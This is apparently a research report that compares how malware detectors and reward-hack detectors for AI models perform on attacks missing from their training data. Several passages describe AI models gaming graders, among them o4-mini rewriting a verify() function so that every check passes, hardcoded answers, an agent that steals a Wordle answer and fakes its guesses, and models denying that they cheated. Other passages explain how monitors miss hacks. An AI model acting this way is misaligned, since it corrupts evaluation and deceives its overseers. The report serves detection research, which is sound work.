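# Will detectors trained on known reward hacks catch new ones? Evidence from malware detection

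## What are reward hacks and malware families, and how are they detected?

Reward hacking is behaviour in which an AI model gets a high score from a grader or reward signal without doing the task the score is meant to measure. Developers use these signals to train models, and evaluators use them to find out what models can do, so reward hacking undermines both training and evaluation. A detector is anything that labels a transcript or a model's internal state as hacking or clean. Researchers build detectors from the hacks they already know about. For decades, security companies have likewise built products by studying known malicious software, or malware, and those products then have to deal with malware that nobody has studied yet.

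Countdown-Code, a small coding environment, gives a simple example of reward hacking. The model must solve an arithmetic puzzle by combining given numbers to reach a target. It writes its answer in one file and can also edit a second file, which contains the function that checks the answer. OpenAI's o4-mini solved the puzzle in some runs, but in others it rewrote the checking function, verify(), so that the check always passed, without being told to cheat. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) includes 167 of these hacking runs in a benchmark for detectors that pools eleven public datasets.

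For malware, suppose that criminals release a program unrelated to anything analysts have seen. Antivirus companies have no signature for it, a signature being a fixed pattern, such as a byte sequence or a file hash, that matches malware they have already analysed. Files that get past every product do turn up. Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025), in *EMBER2024*, followed new uploads to VirusTotal, a website that runs about 70 antivirus products on each file, and collected 6,315 malicious files that none of the products flagged at first. On a new scan at least 30 days later, five or more products flagged each of them. (Some of these files may be altered versions of old malware, which can also slip past a signature.)

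Researchers in both fields want to know how much worse a detector does on kinds of attack that were absent from its training data. This drop in performance is called the generalization gap. Malware researchers have measured it many times and AI researchers only recently, which is why this report compares the two fields.

### What counts as a reward hack

NIST, the US standards institute, describes reward hacking as a training problem in which a model learns unintended solutions that earn a high reward. Quan and colleagues use the term more broadly, for any behaviour that satisfies an evaluation signal without fulfilling the intended task, whether or not the model is being trained. The broader definition suits the study of detectors better because a monitor (a detector that watches an AI model) reads much the same transcript in training and outside it.

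Their benchmark sorts hacks into six categories.

| Category | What the model does | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Output style gaming | Exploits surface features that the grader rewards | A grader counts positive words in a recommendation letter, and the model piles on superlatives |
| Sycophancy | Agrees with the user whatever the facts are | A user states a mistaken opinion, and the model endorses it |
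| Evaluation gaming | Passes an automated check without a real solution | The test uses known documents, and the model hardcodes the expected groupings instead of writing a clustering program |
| Environment exploitation | Manipulates the machinery around the test | Tests time out, and the model changes the timeout instead of fixing the code |
| Reward tampering | Changes the code that computes the score | The model rewrites verify() so that it always passes |
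| Deception | Hides what it did or how it got a result | An agent playing Wordle reads the answer from a file, then types plausible guesses |

The boundaries between categories of reward hack are unclear. Rewriting a test counts as evaluation gaming and rewriting a grading function counts as reward tampering, though a programmer might see little difference. The Wordle agent both steals an answer and covers up the theft. Where one of the source datasets gave a transcript several labels, Quan and colleagues picked one using a fixed order of priority, so a hack's category is partly a convention. Any claim that a detector has caught a "new" kind of hack therefore depends on how researchers defined the categories.

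Exploit types, the level below the six categories, are groups of hacks that work the same way. In *Terminal Wrench*, Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) told three frontier models to look for ways around the checks on command-line tasks, then sorted the resulting 3,632 hacks into eleven types, with some hacks in more than one. The counts are very uneven. In 2,243 transcripts the model wrote a program that passed the tests but contained no real logic. In 428 it replaced or patched system tools, and in just 38 it presented the exploit as legitimate work.

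### How common reward hacking is

Current models differ widely in how often they cheat. In the broadest recent measurement, as of December 2026, the AI safety company Gray Swan ran agents built on 20 models through 25 ordinary scenarios for its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* and measured the share of runs in which the agent cheated. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%, while Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen cheated in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives more of the range, with 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The uncertainty intervals are wide because there were so few scenarios, and the one for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%.

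These rates depend on the test as well as the model. Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 tied on Gray Swan's benchmark, but on another benchmark, peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, found cheating rates of about 10% for Fable 5.2 and about 30% for Opus 5.5. In one environment, adding a single line announcing a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Fable 5.2's rate from 34% to 7%. Models seem to cheat more on cybersecurity tasks. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, audited 22 models and found that 37.1% of their passes involved cheating when nobody had told them not to. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, finds mixed results on whether more capable models hack more often, though their hacks do get more sophisticated.

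### Malware families

A malware family is a group of malicious programs that share code or origin. Conficker, for instance, spread in 2008 and 2009 and went through five major revisions (Raff and Nicholas, 2020, *A Survey of Machine Learning Methods and Challenges for Windows Malware Classification*). Malware writers routinely disguise their code, so two copies of the same variant can do the same thing but have different hashes. Grouping programs into families lets an analyst identify an unfamiliar file as related to known malware.

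Joyce and colleagues counted 6,787 families among the malicious files they collected between September 2023 and December 2024. Twelve of those families have more than 10,000 files each and together make up 34% of all the malicious files, while 3,124 families, nearly half, have five files or fewer. A detector that does well on the twelve largest families can therefore get a good overall score while doing badly on most families.

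New families also keep arriving. In the last 12 weeks of the collection, 75 families that had been absent for the previous 52 weeks appeared at least ten times each. They account for 2,709 files, under 1% of the malware from those 12 weeks.

Family labels are unreliable because antivirus products often disagree about a file's family and malware authors have long stolen code from one another. Joyce and colleagues used software that combines the products' verdicts into one label with a confidence score, because the alternative, expert analysis, is slow. Raff and Nicholas cite a figure of around ten hours for an expert to characterise a single file.

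### Kinds of detector

Signatures take little compute to run, and their matches are rarely wrong, but each signature detects only the malware it was derived from. Learned classifiers are meant to detect other malware too. Engineers train them on large numbers of labelled files, and they then score how malicious any file looks, including files they have not seen before.

The classifier may use static features, which are taken from the file without running it. Joyce and colleagues turn each Windows file into 2,568 numbers that describe properties such as its size, byte statistics, header fields and any signing certificate. The classifier may instead use dynamic features, which are collected by running the program in a virtual machine and recording its behaviour, such as the system functions it calls, the files it creates and the settings it edits. Dynamic analysis takes much more time and computing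 power. It is also harder to fool by scrambling the file, because the program must eventually carry out its malicious behaviour. However, some malware checks for a virtual machine and stays inactive inside one.

The closest thing to a malware signature in reward hack detection is a fixed rule, such as a search for a keyword or a line of code. Quan and colleagues use one to label Countdown-Code runs. They count a run as hacking if and only if the test file is missing the expression that compares the numbers used with the numbers given. This rule works well, but only for this hack in this environment. A looser rule flags any edit to a test file.

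Evaluators can also detect reward hacks by hiding some tests from the model. A program with hardcoded answers passes the visible tests but fails the hidden ones, so the evaluator doesn't need to know in advance what the hack looks like. But an honest bug can also make a program fail a hidden test, and many tasks have no such tests.

The most flexible option is to have a language model read the transcript and judge it. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) compared a language model judge, hidden tests and a check for edited test files on programming problems, and verified all three against human review. The judge was highly effective in unambiguous cases, and hidden tests added very little. This result may not hold for ambiguous cases. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR searched for hacks by OpenAI's o3. Two of the methods were having a second model read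 the outputs and inspecting runs with suspiciously high scores, and both had a very high false-positive rate. Inspecting high-scoring runs also found only the hacks that had worked. When METR read every run in three groups of tasks, it found many more attempts, most of which had been missed because they failed to raise the score.

Asking a model whether it cheated is not a reliable way to detect reward hacks. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks, and Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that most would not admit to cheating when asked.

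An activation probe is a small classifier that uses a language model's activations instead of its text. Activations are the thousands of internal numbers the model computes while producing each word. Researchers fit the probe to activations from examples of hacking and clean behaviour. In the simplest version, the probe is a weighted sum of the activations. Its weights define a direction, a vector in the space of activations, and how far the activations extend along it tracks a concept such as taking a shortcut. Researchers hope that the activations carry evidence of a hack even where the transcript looks innocent.

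A suppressor uses a direction, a probe or a set of the model's parameters to make hacking rarer, either during training or when the model is in use. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* raises probes as a possible tool for both monitoring and suppression. Like a detector, a suppressor fitted to known hacks may not work on new ones.

### Measures

Most detectors give each case a score and flag those above a threshold that someone has to choose. Three measures describe how the detector performs at that threshold. Recall is the share of bad cases that the detector catches. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it wrongly flags. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are bad. The table shows results for one imaginary detector, with the same threshold, on two sets of 10,000 transcripts.

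| | Half are hacks | One in 100 is a hack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hacks caught | 4,000 | 80 |
| Hacks missed | 1,000 | 20 |
| Clean runs flagged | 200 | 396 |
| Clean runs passed | 4,800 | 9,504 |
| Recall | 80% | 80% |
| False-positive rate | 4% | 4% |
| Precision | 95% | 17% |

The detector is the same in every column. When hacks are rare, as they were for GPT-6.2 Sol on Gray Swan's test, false alarms far outnumber real hacks at a 4% false-positive rate. Antivirus vendors need a much lower rate. Raff and Nicholas mention testing with fewer than 20 false positives on over a million files.

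Two further measures cover all thresholds at once. The first, AUROC, is the chance that a random bad case gets a higher score than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It measures how well a detector ranks cases, which is useful to an analyst with a backlog of suspicious files. But it can hide a large drop in recall at strict thresholds, because it also gives weight to thresholds that nobody would use in practice. Bercovich and colleagues had GPT-5.4 score hacking and legitimate transcripts for suspicion, then deleted the agent's commentary, leaving only its commands and their results. AUROC fell only from 0.97 to 0.92, but recall at a threshold that flags 5% of the legitimate runs fell from 0.82 to 0.44.

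PR AUC is the area under the curve that plots precision against recall as the threshold changes. Precision depends on how rare the bad cases are, so PR AUC does too. Guessing scores about 0.5 on the left-hand set in the table and about 0.01 on the right-hand one. Malicious files make up half of EMBER2024's main training and test sets, and hacks make up about half of the transcripts in RH-Detect's main evaluation. A PR AUC from either will therefore overstate how well a detector would perform where one case in a hundred is bad.

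## How should data be split to test a detector on something new?

To measure how well a detector works on something new, researchers hold some of their data out of training and test on it. The score depends heavily on which data they hold out. The table lists six designs, roughly from weakest to strongest, though the last three test different things and their order is loose.

| Design | What the training data lack | What training and test data may still share |
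| --- | --- | --- |
| Random split | The individual test cases | Near-copies, families, sources and dates |
| Random split without near-duplicates | The test cases and close copies of them | Families, sources and dates |
| Time split | Everything after a certain date | Older families, and near-copies of older files |
| Leave one family or exploit type out | One whole kind of attack | Sources, and closely related kinds of attack |
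| Leave one source out | One whole dataset | Kinds of attack that occur in several datasets |
| Previously missed attacks | Attacks that earlier detectors failed to catch | Families and dates |

### Random splits and near-duplicates

In a random split, researchers shuffle their cases and set some aside for testing. A common version, k-fold cross-validation, divides the data into k parts and tests on each part in turn after training on the rest. The score is a fair estimate of how the detector would do on more cases like those in the data. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) point out in *TESSERACT* that cross-validation probably puts at least one sample of every family into the training set, so the score is weak evidence of how the detector would do on new families.

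The difference can be very large. Nunes, Buto and colleagues (2015), in *Malware Task Identification*, used a malware generator to produce 1,000 programs for each of several carriers, a carrier being the template that delivers the malicious functions. They then tried to predict which functions each program had. On a random split their best method made essentially no mistakes. When they left one carrier out of training, it found only about 40% of the functions. (This is a test of describing malware, which is harder than detecting it, and generated programs are more uniform than real ones, so the size of the drop may not carry over.)

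Removing near-duplicates makes a random split a somewhat harder test. Malware collections contain many near-identical files, and a detector can classify one correctly because it trained on another. Joyce and colleagues compared files using a fuzzy hash, which gives similar files similar values, and discarded any file too close to one they had already picked from the same week. Near-copies from different weeks could still remain in the dataset.

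Liu, Caragea and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Train-Test Leakage on Machine Learning-based Android Malware Detection*, measured how much such copies inflate scores. They reran a published study of Android detectors trained only on apps older than the test apps. About 10–40% of the test apps in one dataset, and 10–30% in the other, had exactly the same features as a training app. In the second dataset, with the smallest budget for labelling new apps, the best detector missed 30% of the malware in the full test set and 56% after the copies were removed. Removing copies can also change which detector looks better. In the researchers' own data, a traditional classifier beat a neural network at first, but once the copies were removed, the neural network won in seven of eight test periods.

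Liu and colleagues argue for leaving copies of old malware out of the test, even though a detector in use will meet them. They say that signatures can already deal with known malware efficiently, and that a learned classifier is most useful on the files that remain. That seems right to me for malware and for any other test meant to measure performance on something new.

Duplicates within the training set are also a problem. *Towards a Fair Comparison and Realistic Evaluation Framework of Android Malware Detectors* (2022) reports that removing them lowered the false-positive rate of almost every detector while recall stayed similar, probably because a few large groups of near-identical apps no longer dominated training.

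Related examples can also end up in both the training and test sets of reward hacking data, because several datasets pair a hacking and a clean response to the same prompt. Quan and colleagues keep all responses to an identical prompt in the same set. Their check only finds exact matches, so a reworded prompt can still appear in both.

### Splitting by time

A time split trains the detector on cases from before some date and tests it on later ones, which is closer to how people use detectors. Pendlebury and colleagues set three rules for such a test:

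1. Every training sample must be older than every test sample. Otherwise the detector learns from information that nobody would have had at the time.
2. Within each test period, such as a month, the malicious and harmless samples must come from the same dates. If the malware is older, a classifier can succeed by looking for recently introduced Android functions.
3. The share of malware in the test set must be close to its share in the real world, which they put at about 10% for Android apps. Researchers may change the share in the training set, but not in the test set.

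The same precautions make sense for transcripts. If all the hacks came from a new model and all the clean runs from an older one, a monitor could learn to tell the two models apart.

Ignoring the ratio of malware to harmless software in the test set can make a poor detector look excellent. Pendlebury and colleagues trained a detector, MaMaDroid, on data that were 90% malware and tested it on newer data. Its F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, was 0.96 when malware made up 90% of the test set and 0.30 when it made up 10%.

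The researchers trained detectors on Android apps from 2014 and tested them on apps from 2015 and 2016, using a realistic ratio of malware to benign apps throughout. MaMaDroid's F1 score was 0.83 under cross-validation and 0.32 under the time split. The score for Drebin, a linear classifier that uses static features, fell from 0.91 to 0.58. Windows detectors can also do worse on newer files. Raff and Nicholas describe an experiment by Saxe and Berlin in which recall, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, fell from 95.2% to 67.7% when the test files were newer than the training files. The experiment relied on the compile date recorded in each file, which malware authors can fake.

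To measure decay over time, Pendlebury and colleagues calculate a score for each month and take the area under the resulting curve. They call this AUT, for Area Under Time. For N monthly scores, f₁ to f_N, the formula is:

AUT = [(f₁ + f₂)/2 + (f₂ + f₃)/2 + … + (f_(N−1) + f_N)/2] / (N − 1)

A detector with a perfect score every month has an AUT of 1. Monthly scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 give an AUT of 0.7, but so does a constant 0.7, so the curve is still worth checking. Over 24 months, Drebin had an AUT of 0.58 and a deep learning detector had 0.64, even though Drebin did better for the first few months. The ranking reversed when Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024), in *TESSERACT*'s extended version, tested both approaches on apps up to 2018. Drebin scored 0.47 and the deep learning detector 0.36.

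A time split can still hide a failure on new families, because most new malware belongs to old families. Suppose a detector catches 98% of the malware from known families and 60% of the malware from new ones, and that new families make up 5% of the malware in the test set. Its overall recall is:

0.95 × 98% + 0.05 × 60% = 96.1%

The detector misses two in five samples from new families, but its overall recall is less than two points below its recall on known families. Even if it missed every sample from a new family, overall recall would be 93.1%. New families can make up an even smaller share of real test sets. In EMBER2024's test set, the 75 new families account for under 1% of the malware, so a detector could miss all of their samples and lose only 0.9 points of overall recall.

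A detector can also do badly on a time split that contains no new families, because old families change. *AndroTruth* (2025) isolates this effect by training on earlier samples and testing on later samples from the same families. The two models in this experiment predicted a sample's family, not whether it was malicious, and both did substantially worse than on a random split. A drop on an ordinary time split is therefore weak evidence about new families unless the researchers report results on those families separately.

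### Leaving out a family or exploit type

The most direct way to test a detector on new families is to leave whole families out of training. In *Small Effect Sizes in Malware Detection?*, Patel, Lu and colleagues (2023) built splits in which no family appears in both the training and test data. They took 10,000 files from each of the 184 most frequent families in a public malware collection. For each family, they trained a classifier on that family's files plus an equal number of harmless ones, then measured its recall on all 184 families. The resulting 184 × 184 grid shows how well training on one family carries over to another.

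They then searched the grid for ten training families and ten different test families such that recall for every pair was close to a target of 90% for an Easy split, 50% for Medium or 25% for Hard. Recall initially had to be within five percentage points of the target, but the search loosened this margin when it could not find enough families. They made ten splits at each level and tried four detectors on them.

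| Detector | Ordinary split | Easy | Medium | Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Byte n-grams (short byte sequences) | 94.87% | 79.48% | 66.06% | 58.52% |
| MalConv (neural network on raw bytes) | 91.14% | 85.88% | 63.81% | 44.73% |
| MalConvGCT (an extension of MalConv) | 93.29% | 83.43% | 61.51% | 33.49% |
| XGBoost (decision trees on expert-designed features) | 99.64% | 99.08% | 90.80% | 72.80% |

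Smaller training sets do not explain the drop, since random splits of the same size still gave at least 90% accuracy. Patel and colleagues also call the figures in the table accuracy, but 33.49% would be worse than guessing on a test set that is half malware, so the figures may be closer to recall.

The researchers chose the families in the Hard column for being hard, so the column doesn't estimate the average loss on a new family. They wanted a benchmark on which academics could see improvements without needing millions of files. They chose the splits using MalConv's results, but the same splits were also hard for XGBoost, which uses quite different features. This suggests that some families are far from others whatever the detector.

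Results also varied widely between families. When Patel and colleagues trained MalConv on the five families that generalized best, average recall was about 70%, but recall on individual families was sometimes far higher or lower. Training on more of the families that generalized well, up to 35, gave average recall between 71% and 81%. Training on the ten families that generalized worst gave nearly 100% recall on those ten and almost none on the rest. A researcher who leaves out just one family could therefore get almost any recall, so it is much better to leave out each family in turn and report all the results.

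The same procedure works for reward hacks. For example, a researcher could train a detector on ten of the eleven exploit types in Terminal Wrench, test it on the one left out, and repeat this until each type has been left out once.

### Leaving out a data source

Malicious and harmless samples often come from different sources, and a classifier can learn to recognise the source. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) describes an Android malware classifier for which the address play.google.com was among the five features that counted most towards labelling an app harmless. Performance dropped significantly when the researchers considered only apps from Google Play.

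In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) tested for this problem in an activation probe on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model. The probe was trained to detect prompt attacks, which are inputs meant to make a language model break its rules or obey an outsider's instructions. Fomin left out each of 17 datasets in turn, trained the probe on the others, and pooled the results. AUROC fell from 0.996 under cross-validation to 0.912 when whole datasets were left out.

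Eleven of the 17 datasets are entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so anything that identifies one of them also reveals the label. A separate classifier could identify the dataset from the model's activations with 96.6% accuracy. But removing 14 suspicious features hardly changed the score, so Fomin does not claim that such shortcuts cause the drop.

For reward hacks, Quan and colleagues left out each of six sources in turn. They used nothing from the omitted source to train the detector, set thresholds or choose a version of the detector. This is a strict test of whether a detector works on a new dataset, but the exploits in that dataset may not be new. Evaluation gaming, for instance, occurs in several of the sources.

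Leaving out an exploit type has the opposite weakness, since the training examples may come from the same sources as the test examples and share their formatting. Fomin criticizes an earlier detector, TaskTracker, on these grounds, because its developers held out types of attack but drew training and test examples from the same datasets. A stricter design would test on one exploit type from one source and exclude from training all examples of that type and all examples from that source. This requires several sources that label exploits the same way, which is uncommon.

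### Collecting attacks that earlier detectors missed

Researchers can also build a test set from attacks that earlier detectors missed, as Joyce and colleagues did for EMBER2024's challenge set. Such a set can show whether a new detector catches attacks that the old ones miss. It is a poor guide to performance on new attacks in general, because its contents depend on the weaknesses of particular products, and a detector that resembles those products will probably do badly. The attacks may also belong to known families and just be disguised in a new way. The set also leaves out attacks that nobody ever discovers.

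The equivalent for reward hacking would be a set of hacks that existing monitors missed and people found by reading every run. Reading every run takes a lot of work, but METR's experience with o3 suggests that it would find hacks that other methods miss.

### Measuring the gap

Two measures of the generalization gap are useful. The difference is recall on known kinds of attack minus recall on new kinds, in percentage points. The ratio is the miss rate on new kinds divided by the miss rate on known kinds. If recall is 98% on known families and 60% on new ones, the difference is 38 percentage points, and the miss rate is 20 times as high on new families (40% against 2%). Recall on known kinds should be measured on samples that were not in the training set.

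The gap in points shows how many more attacks get through, while the ratio of error rates shows how misleading the ordinary test was. The two measures can rank detectors differently. In Patel and colleagues' table, byte n-grams lost 36 points between the ordinary and Hard splits, and XGBoost lost 27. But the error rate rose about eightfold for byte n-grams and about 76-fold for XGBoost, which had made almost no errors on the ordinary split. When the error rate on known kinds is that low, a few mistakes can change the ratio a lot, so it makes sense to report both figures.

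A low score on a held-out group might only mean that the group is difficult. One way to check is to compare two detectors on the same group, one trained with examples of it and one without. Fomin's results allow a rough comparison, although the two sets of test samples differ somewhat. On the deepset dataset, accuracy was 80.2% with deepset in training and 77.7% without it, so deepset seems hard either way. On the jayavibhav dataset, accuracy fell from 94.5% to 69.1% when jayavibhav was left out of training.

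Researchers also have to set the detector's threshold without using the held-out group. For example, a monitor might give clean transcripts scores of around 0.1, known hacks around 0.9, and a new type of hack around 0.4. Its AUROC on the new type would be perfect, and a threshold of 0.3 would catch every new hack. But a developer who had only seen known hacks might well choose 0.5 and miss them all. If researchers used the new hacks to set the threshold, they could report a recall of 100% when the developer would get 0%. Fomin found that the best threshold did vary widely depending on which dataset was left out.

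Developers need some data to choose a threshold. They can use the latest part of the training period, which leaves the test period untouched. Pendlebury and colleagues similarly use that part to tune the share of malware in the training set. If the data is split by exploit type instead, a developer could hold out a second known type and use it to set the threshold.

False-positive rates can change on new data as well. With a fixed threshold, Fomin's probe wrongly flagged 0.8% of a set of harmless Enron emails when its training data included other Enron emails, and 17.4% when it included none. A detector may keep its recall on a new source only because it flags far more of everything, so a test needs new harmless cases as well as new attacks.

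### How many types are enough?

Suppose researchers hold out ten randomly chosen exploit types and the detector misses none of them. Count a type as missed if the detector catches, say, less than half of its examples. If the detector would miss a fraction p of all exploit types, its chance of missing none of the ten is (1 − p)^10. This chance is 5% when p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 26%. So at 95% confidence, the detector could still miss about a quarter of all types.

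| Types held out, with none missed | Share of all types that the detector might still miss |
| --- | --- |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 184 | 1.6% |

A million transcripts of the same ten types would give a very precise estimate of recall on each type, but the 26% upper limit would stay the same. If the detector missed one of the ten types, the limit would be 39%.

Even these limits are optimistic, because they assume the held-out types are a random draw from all the types the detector will face. Raff and Nicholas note that nobody can sample randomly from all possible programs, and the same is true of reward hacks. The known exploit types are the ones somebody has noticed, so they are probably easier to detect than the rest. A detector also tends to catch or miss related types together, so ten types may provide less evidence than ten independent draws.

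The calculation also depends on what counts as a separate type. TRACE, one of the sources in RH-Detect, sorts its hacks into 54 subcategories, which Quan and colleagues merge into their six broader categories. A detector that missed none of 54 types might still miss about 5% of types, while one that missed none of six might miss 39%.

Splitting by the finest categories makes the result look more certain but the test easier. Evaluation gaming includes hardcoded answers, modified tests, stolen answer keys, manipulated timings and gaming of test coverage. A researcher who leaves out only modified tests keeps four related exploits in the training data. Leaving out all of evaluation gaming is a much harder test, and perhaps unrealistic, since any developer today would have some examples of hardcoded answers. Researchers should ideally report both results, because the fine split is closer to testing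 on a new variation of a known trick, while the coarse split is closer to testing on a new trick.

In either version, held-out exploits can stay in the training data when runs have more than one label. RH-Detect also includes runs from METR's MALT dataset, some of which have several labels. When categorizing these runs, Quan and colleagues give sabotage priority over hardcoded solutions, and they count sabotage as deception. A run with both labels therefore goes under deception, and it would stay in the training data if someone held out evaluation gaming, despite the hardcoded solution. To avoid this, researchers can remove every transcript labeled with the held-out exploit, whatever its other labels.

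Researchers could group exploits with less reliance on names by building a grid like Patel and colleagues'. They would train a detector on each exploit type alone and test it on all the others. If recall between two types is high in both directions, it makes sense to hold them out together. The groups could depend on the detector, but for malware, Patel and colleagues got nearly identical grids from MalConv and XGBoost.

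## How much do malware detectors lose on families they have never seen?

The loss in detection on unseen families ranges from none to nearly total and depends heavily on the family. The tests also differ in how new the malware is to the detector. Some leave whole families out of training, while others freeze a product's updates or give the detector a few samples from the new family.

### Signatures

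A signature can only match a file that contains its pattern. *Neurlux* (Jindal, Salls and colleagues, 2019) lists several ways a malware author can change an old program's signature, including encrypting it, recompiling it, and packing it, which means wrapping it in code that unpacks it when it runs. The paper cites a finding that more than half of new malware is a repacked version of existing malware. So a signature often misses an old program that has been repacked, and it is even less likely to catch code written from scratch.

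Signatures are deliberately narrow. *Data Mining Methods for Detection of New Malicious Executables* (Schultz, Eskin and colleagues) explains that signature methods are designed to keep the false-positive rate as close to zero as possible. A looser pattern would match more new malware, but also more harmless programs.

"Data Mining Methods for Detection of New Malicious Executables" (2001) compared signatures with learned classifiers on 3,265 malicious and 1,001 harmless programs. An off-the-shelf scanner already had signatures for all of the malware, so the researchers wrote their own signature generator. For each malicious program in the training set, it joined the byte sequences found only in malware into one signature. The two main learned classifiers, one using a program's text strings and the other its bytes, were based on Naive Bayes, a method that combines evidence from many features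 as if they were independent.

| Method | Recall on new files | False-positive rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Signatures | 33.75% | 0% |
| Naive Bayes on strings | 97.43% | 3.80% |
| Multi-Naive Bayes on bytes | 97.76% | 6.01% |

The signatures caught 100% of the programs they came from, so their recall fell by 66 points on new files. The learned classifiers did far better, but part of their advantage came from accepting more false alarms. At a false-positive rate of 0.39%, recall was 65.62%, which is about twice the figure for signatures instead of three times. (With 1,001 harmless programs, 0.39% is about four files, so that rate is only a rough estimate.)

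These results come from fivefold cross-validation, which splits the files at random, so the "new" files weren't necessarily from new families. Signatures probably caught a third of them because those files were related to files in the training set. The collection also contained only malware that a commercial scanner already recognised. Recall on a new family would probably have been lower for every method in the table.

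### Antivirus products with frozen updates

Commercial products combine signatures with other methods, such as hand-written rules and monitoring of a program's behaviour. For its *Heuristic / Behavioural Tests*, a series with reports from 2009 to 2015, AV-Comparatives stopped updating these products and then ran them on malware that appeared later. This is a time split applied to a whole product, so most of the new files may still belong to old families.

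AV-Comparatives tested 16 products on more than 23,000 samples from a single week in August 2009. Half of the products earned the highest ranking, according to Virus Bulletin's *AV-Comparatives releases latest retrospective figures* (2009). The rankings took false positives into account. Virus Bulletin's *Latest AV-Comparatives results released* (2009) reports that in the previous round Avira detected the most new malware by some margin, but the testers penalised it for false alarms and gave the top award to Microsoft, Kaspersky and Eset.

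AV-Comparatives (2012) wrote that products were often advertised with much higher detection rates on new malware than they reached in its test. It added that the claims could be true for other samples or a different test period. Any single detection rate for "unknown malware" depends on how long the product has gone without updates and on which files the testers collect.

In later tests, AV-Comparatives ran the products offline, without the cloud services that many of them rely on, to measure protection in the period before an update arrives (*Retrospective / Proactive Test 2014*). Besides scanning files, it executed malware to see whether the products would block its behaviour. In the *Retrospective / Proactive Test 2015*, products last updated on 3 March 2015 were tested on 1,463 new samples. A customer with current updates and an internet connection would be better protected than these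 tests suggest.

### Drebin with no samples or ten

Drebin, the Android classifier that lost a third of its F1 score under a time split, also did badly on new families. Arp, Spreitzenbarth and colleagues (2014), in *Drebin*, trained and tested it on 123,453 harmless and 5,560 malicious apps from 2010 to 2012. Drebin describes an app by which of about 545,000 features it has, such as a request for permission to send text messages or a particular web address in the code. Training gives each feature s a weight w_s, and the score for an app x is a simple sum:

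score(x) = Σ w_s, over all features s that x contains

On random splits, Drebin caught 94% of the malware at a false-positive rate of 1%.

The researchers then took each of the 20 largest families in turn and trained Drebin without it. Drebin had difficulty detecting a family with no training samples, and the researchers concluded that it "can not spot unknown malware from the very start". When they put ten random samples of the family back into the training set, average detection rose by more than 25 percent, and Drebin detected every sample of three families. They explain that many members of a family are slightly modified versions of the same app, so a few training samples help Drebin detect the others.

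The weights give some idea of what carries over to a new family. For GoldDream, a family that steals data from phones, the features that contributed most to the score were a function for sending text messages, with a weight of 1.07, and the web address lebar.gicp.net, with 0.93. The text message function was also the top feature for FakeInstaller, the largest family. A detector that had never seen GoldDream could therefore still learn to treat the function as a sign of malware, but it could learn this about the address only if another family used it too.

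One family, Gappusin, was hard to detect even when its samples were in the training set. Gappusin mainly downloads other malicious apps, so it has few suspicious features of its own. If the researchers had tested it only without training samples, they might have blamed the low recall on the family being new.

### Leaving out broad types of malware

Behaviour could carry over to new families better than code or web addresses, because malware writers have similar goals. In *Early-Stage Malware Prediction Using Recurrent Neural Networks*, Rhode, Burnap and Jones (2017) tested this with ten measurements of computer activity, such as processor use, memory use and packets sent. They ran each of 2,286 malicious and 2,345 harmless files in a virtual machine, recorded the measurements every second, and gave the sequence to a neural network.

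The researchers removed one type of malware at a time, trained a new model on the rest, and tested it on the type they had removed. Their "families" are broad types, such as trojans (malware that poses as something harmless) and adware. The test sets contained only malware, so the reported accuracy is recall. The table leaves out rootkits because there were only 11.

| Type left out | Files | Recall at 1 second | Recall at 5 seconds | Recall at 10 seconds |
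| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trojans | 1,382 | 11.16% | 73.86% | 56.24% |
| Viruses | 407 | 91.26% | 83.54% | 82.26% |
| Adware | 180 | 90.68% | 59.59% | 73.50% |
| Backdoors | 123 | 91.30% | 82.28% | 80.70% |
| Bots | 76 | 93.06% | 90.16% | 87.50% |
| Worms | 24 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The one-second figures are hard to interpret, although they look impressive for every type except trojans. At one second, the detector wrongly flagged 33% of the harmless files in the ordinary test set, which was a time split. A detector that flags so many files will catch a lot of new malware whether or not it can tell malware from harmless files. The five-second column is a better guide, because at five seconds the detector's false-positive rate on the ordinary test set was 2% and its recall was 90%. In that column, recall was about 30 points below 90% for adware, 16 points below for trojans, and no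 lower for bots. This comparison is still rough, because Rhode and colleagues retrained the model for each type and did not report new false-positive rates.

Trojans made up more than half of the malware, so leaving them out also left much less malware to train on. Rhode and colleagues suggest this as a reason for the very low recall on trojans in the first seconds. They also suggest that the model had never seen how trojans get onto a machine, but recognised some of what they did afterwards.

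The researchers repeated the experiment with six narrower groups, each a particular kind of trojan or virus, and left other trojans and viruses in the training data. At five seconds, recall was between 82% and 94% for five of the groups and 63% for the sixth, a virus called Scar. Except for Scar, recall was higher than for trojans as a whole, which fits the general rule that finer categories make an easier test.

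Ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands payment, gives the cleanest comparison because the researchers trained one model without ransomware and another with half of their roughly 3,000 ransomware samples included. At five seconds, recall was 86.77% without ransomware in training and 98.29% with it. Leaving ransomware out lowered recall by 11.5 points and made the miss rate nearly eight times as high.

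Some of this loss may come from a change in the source of the files. Most of the ransomware came from VirusShare, an online malware collection, while the other malware came from VirusTotal and free software sites. For the model trained on half the ransomware, the training data therefore included examples from the new source as well as the new type. That model was also trained on many more malicious files, which could make it more likely to flag any file.

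### One family with no misses

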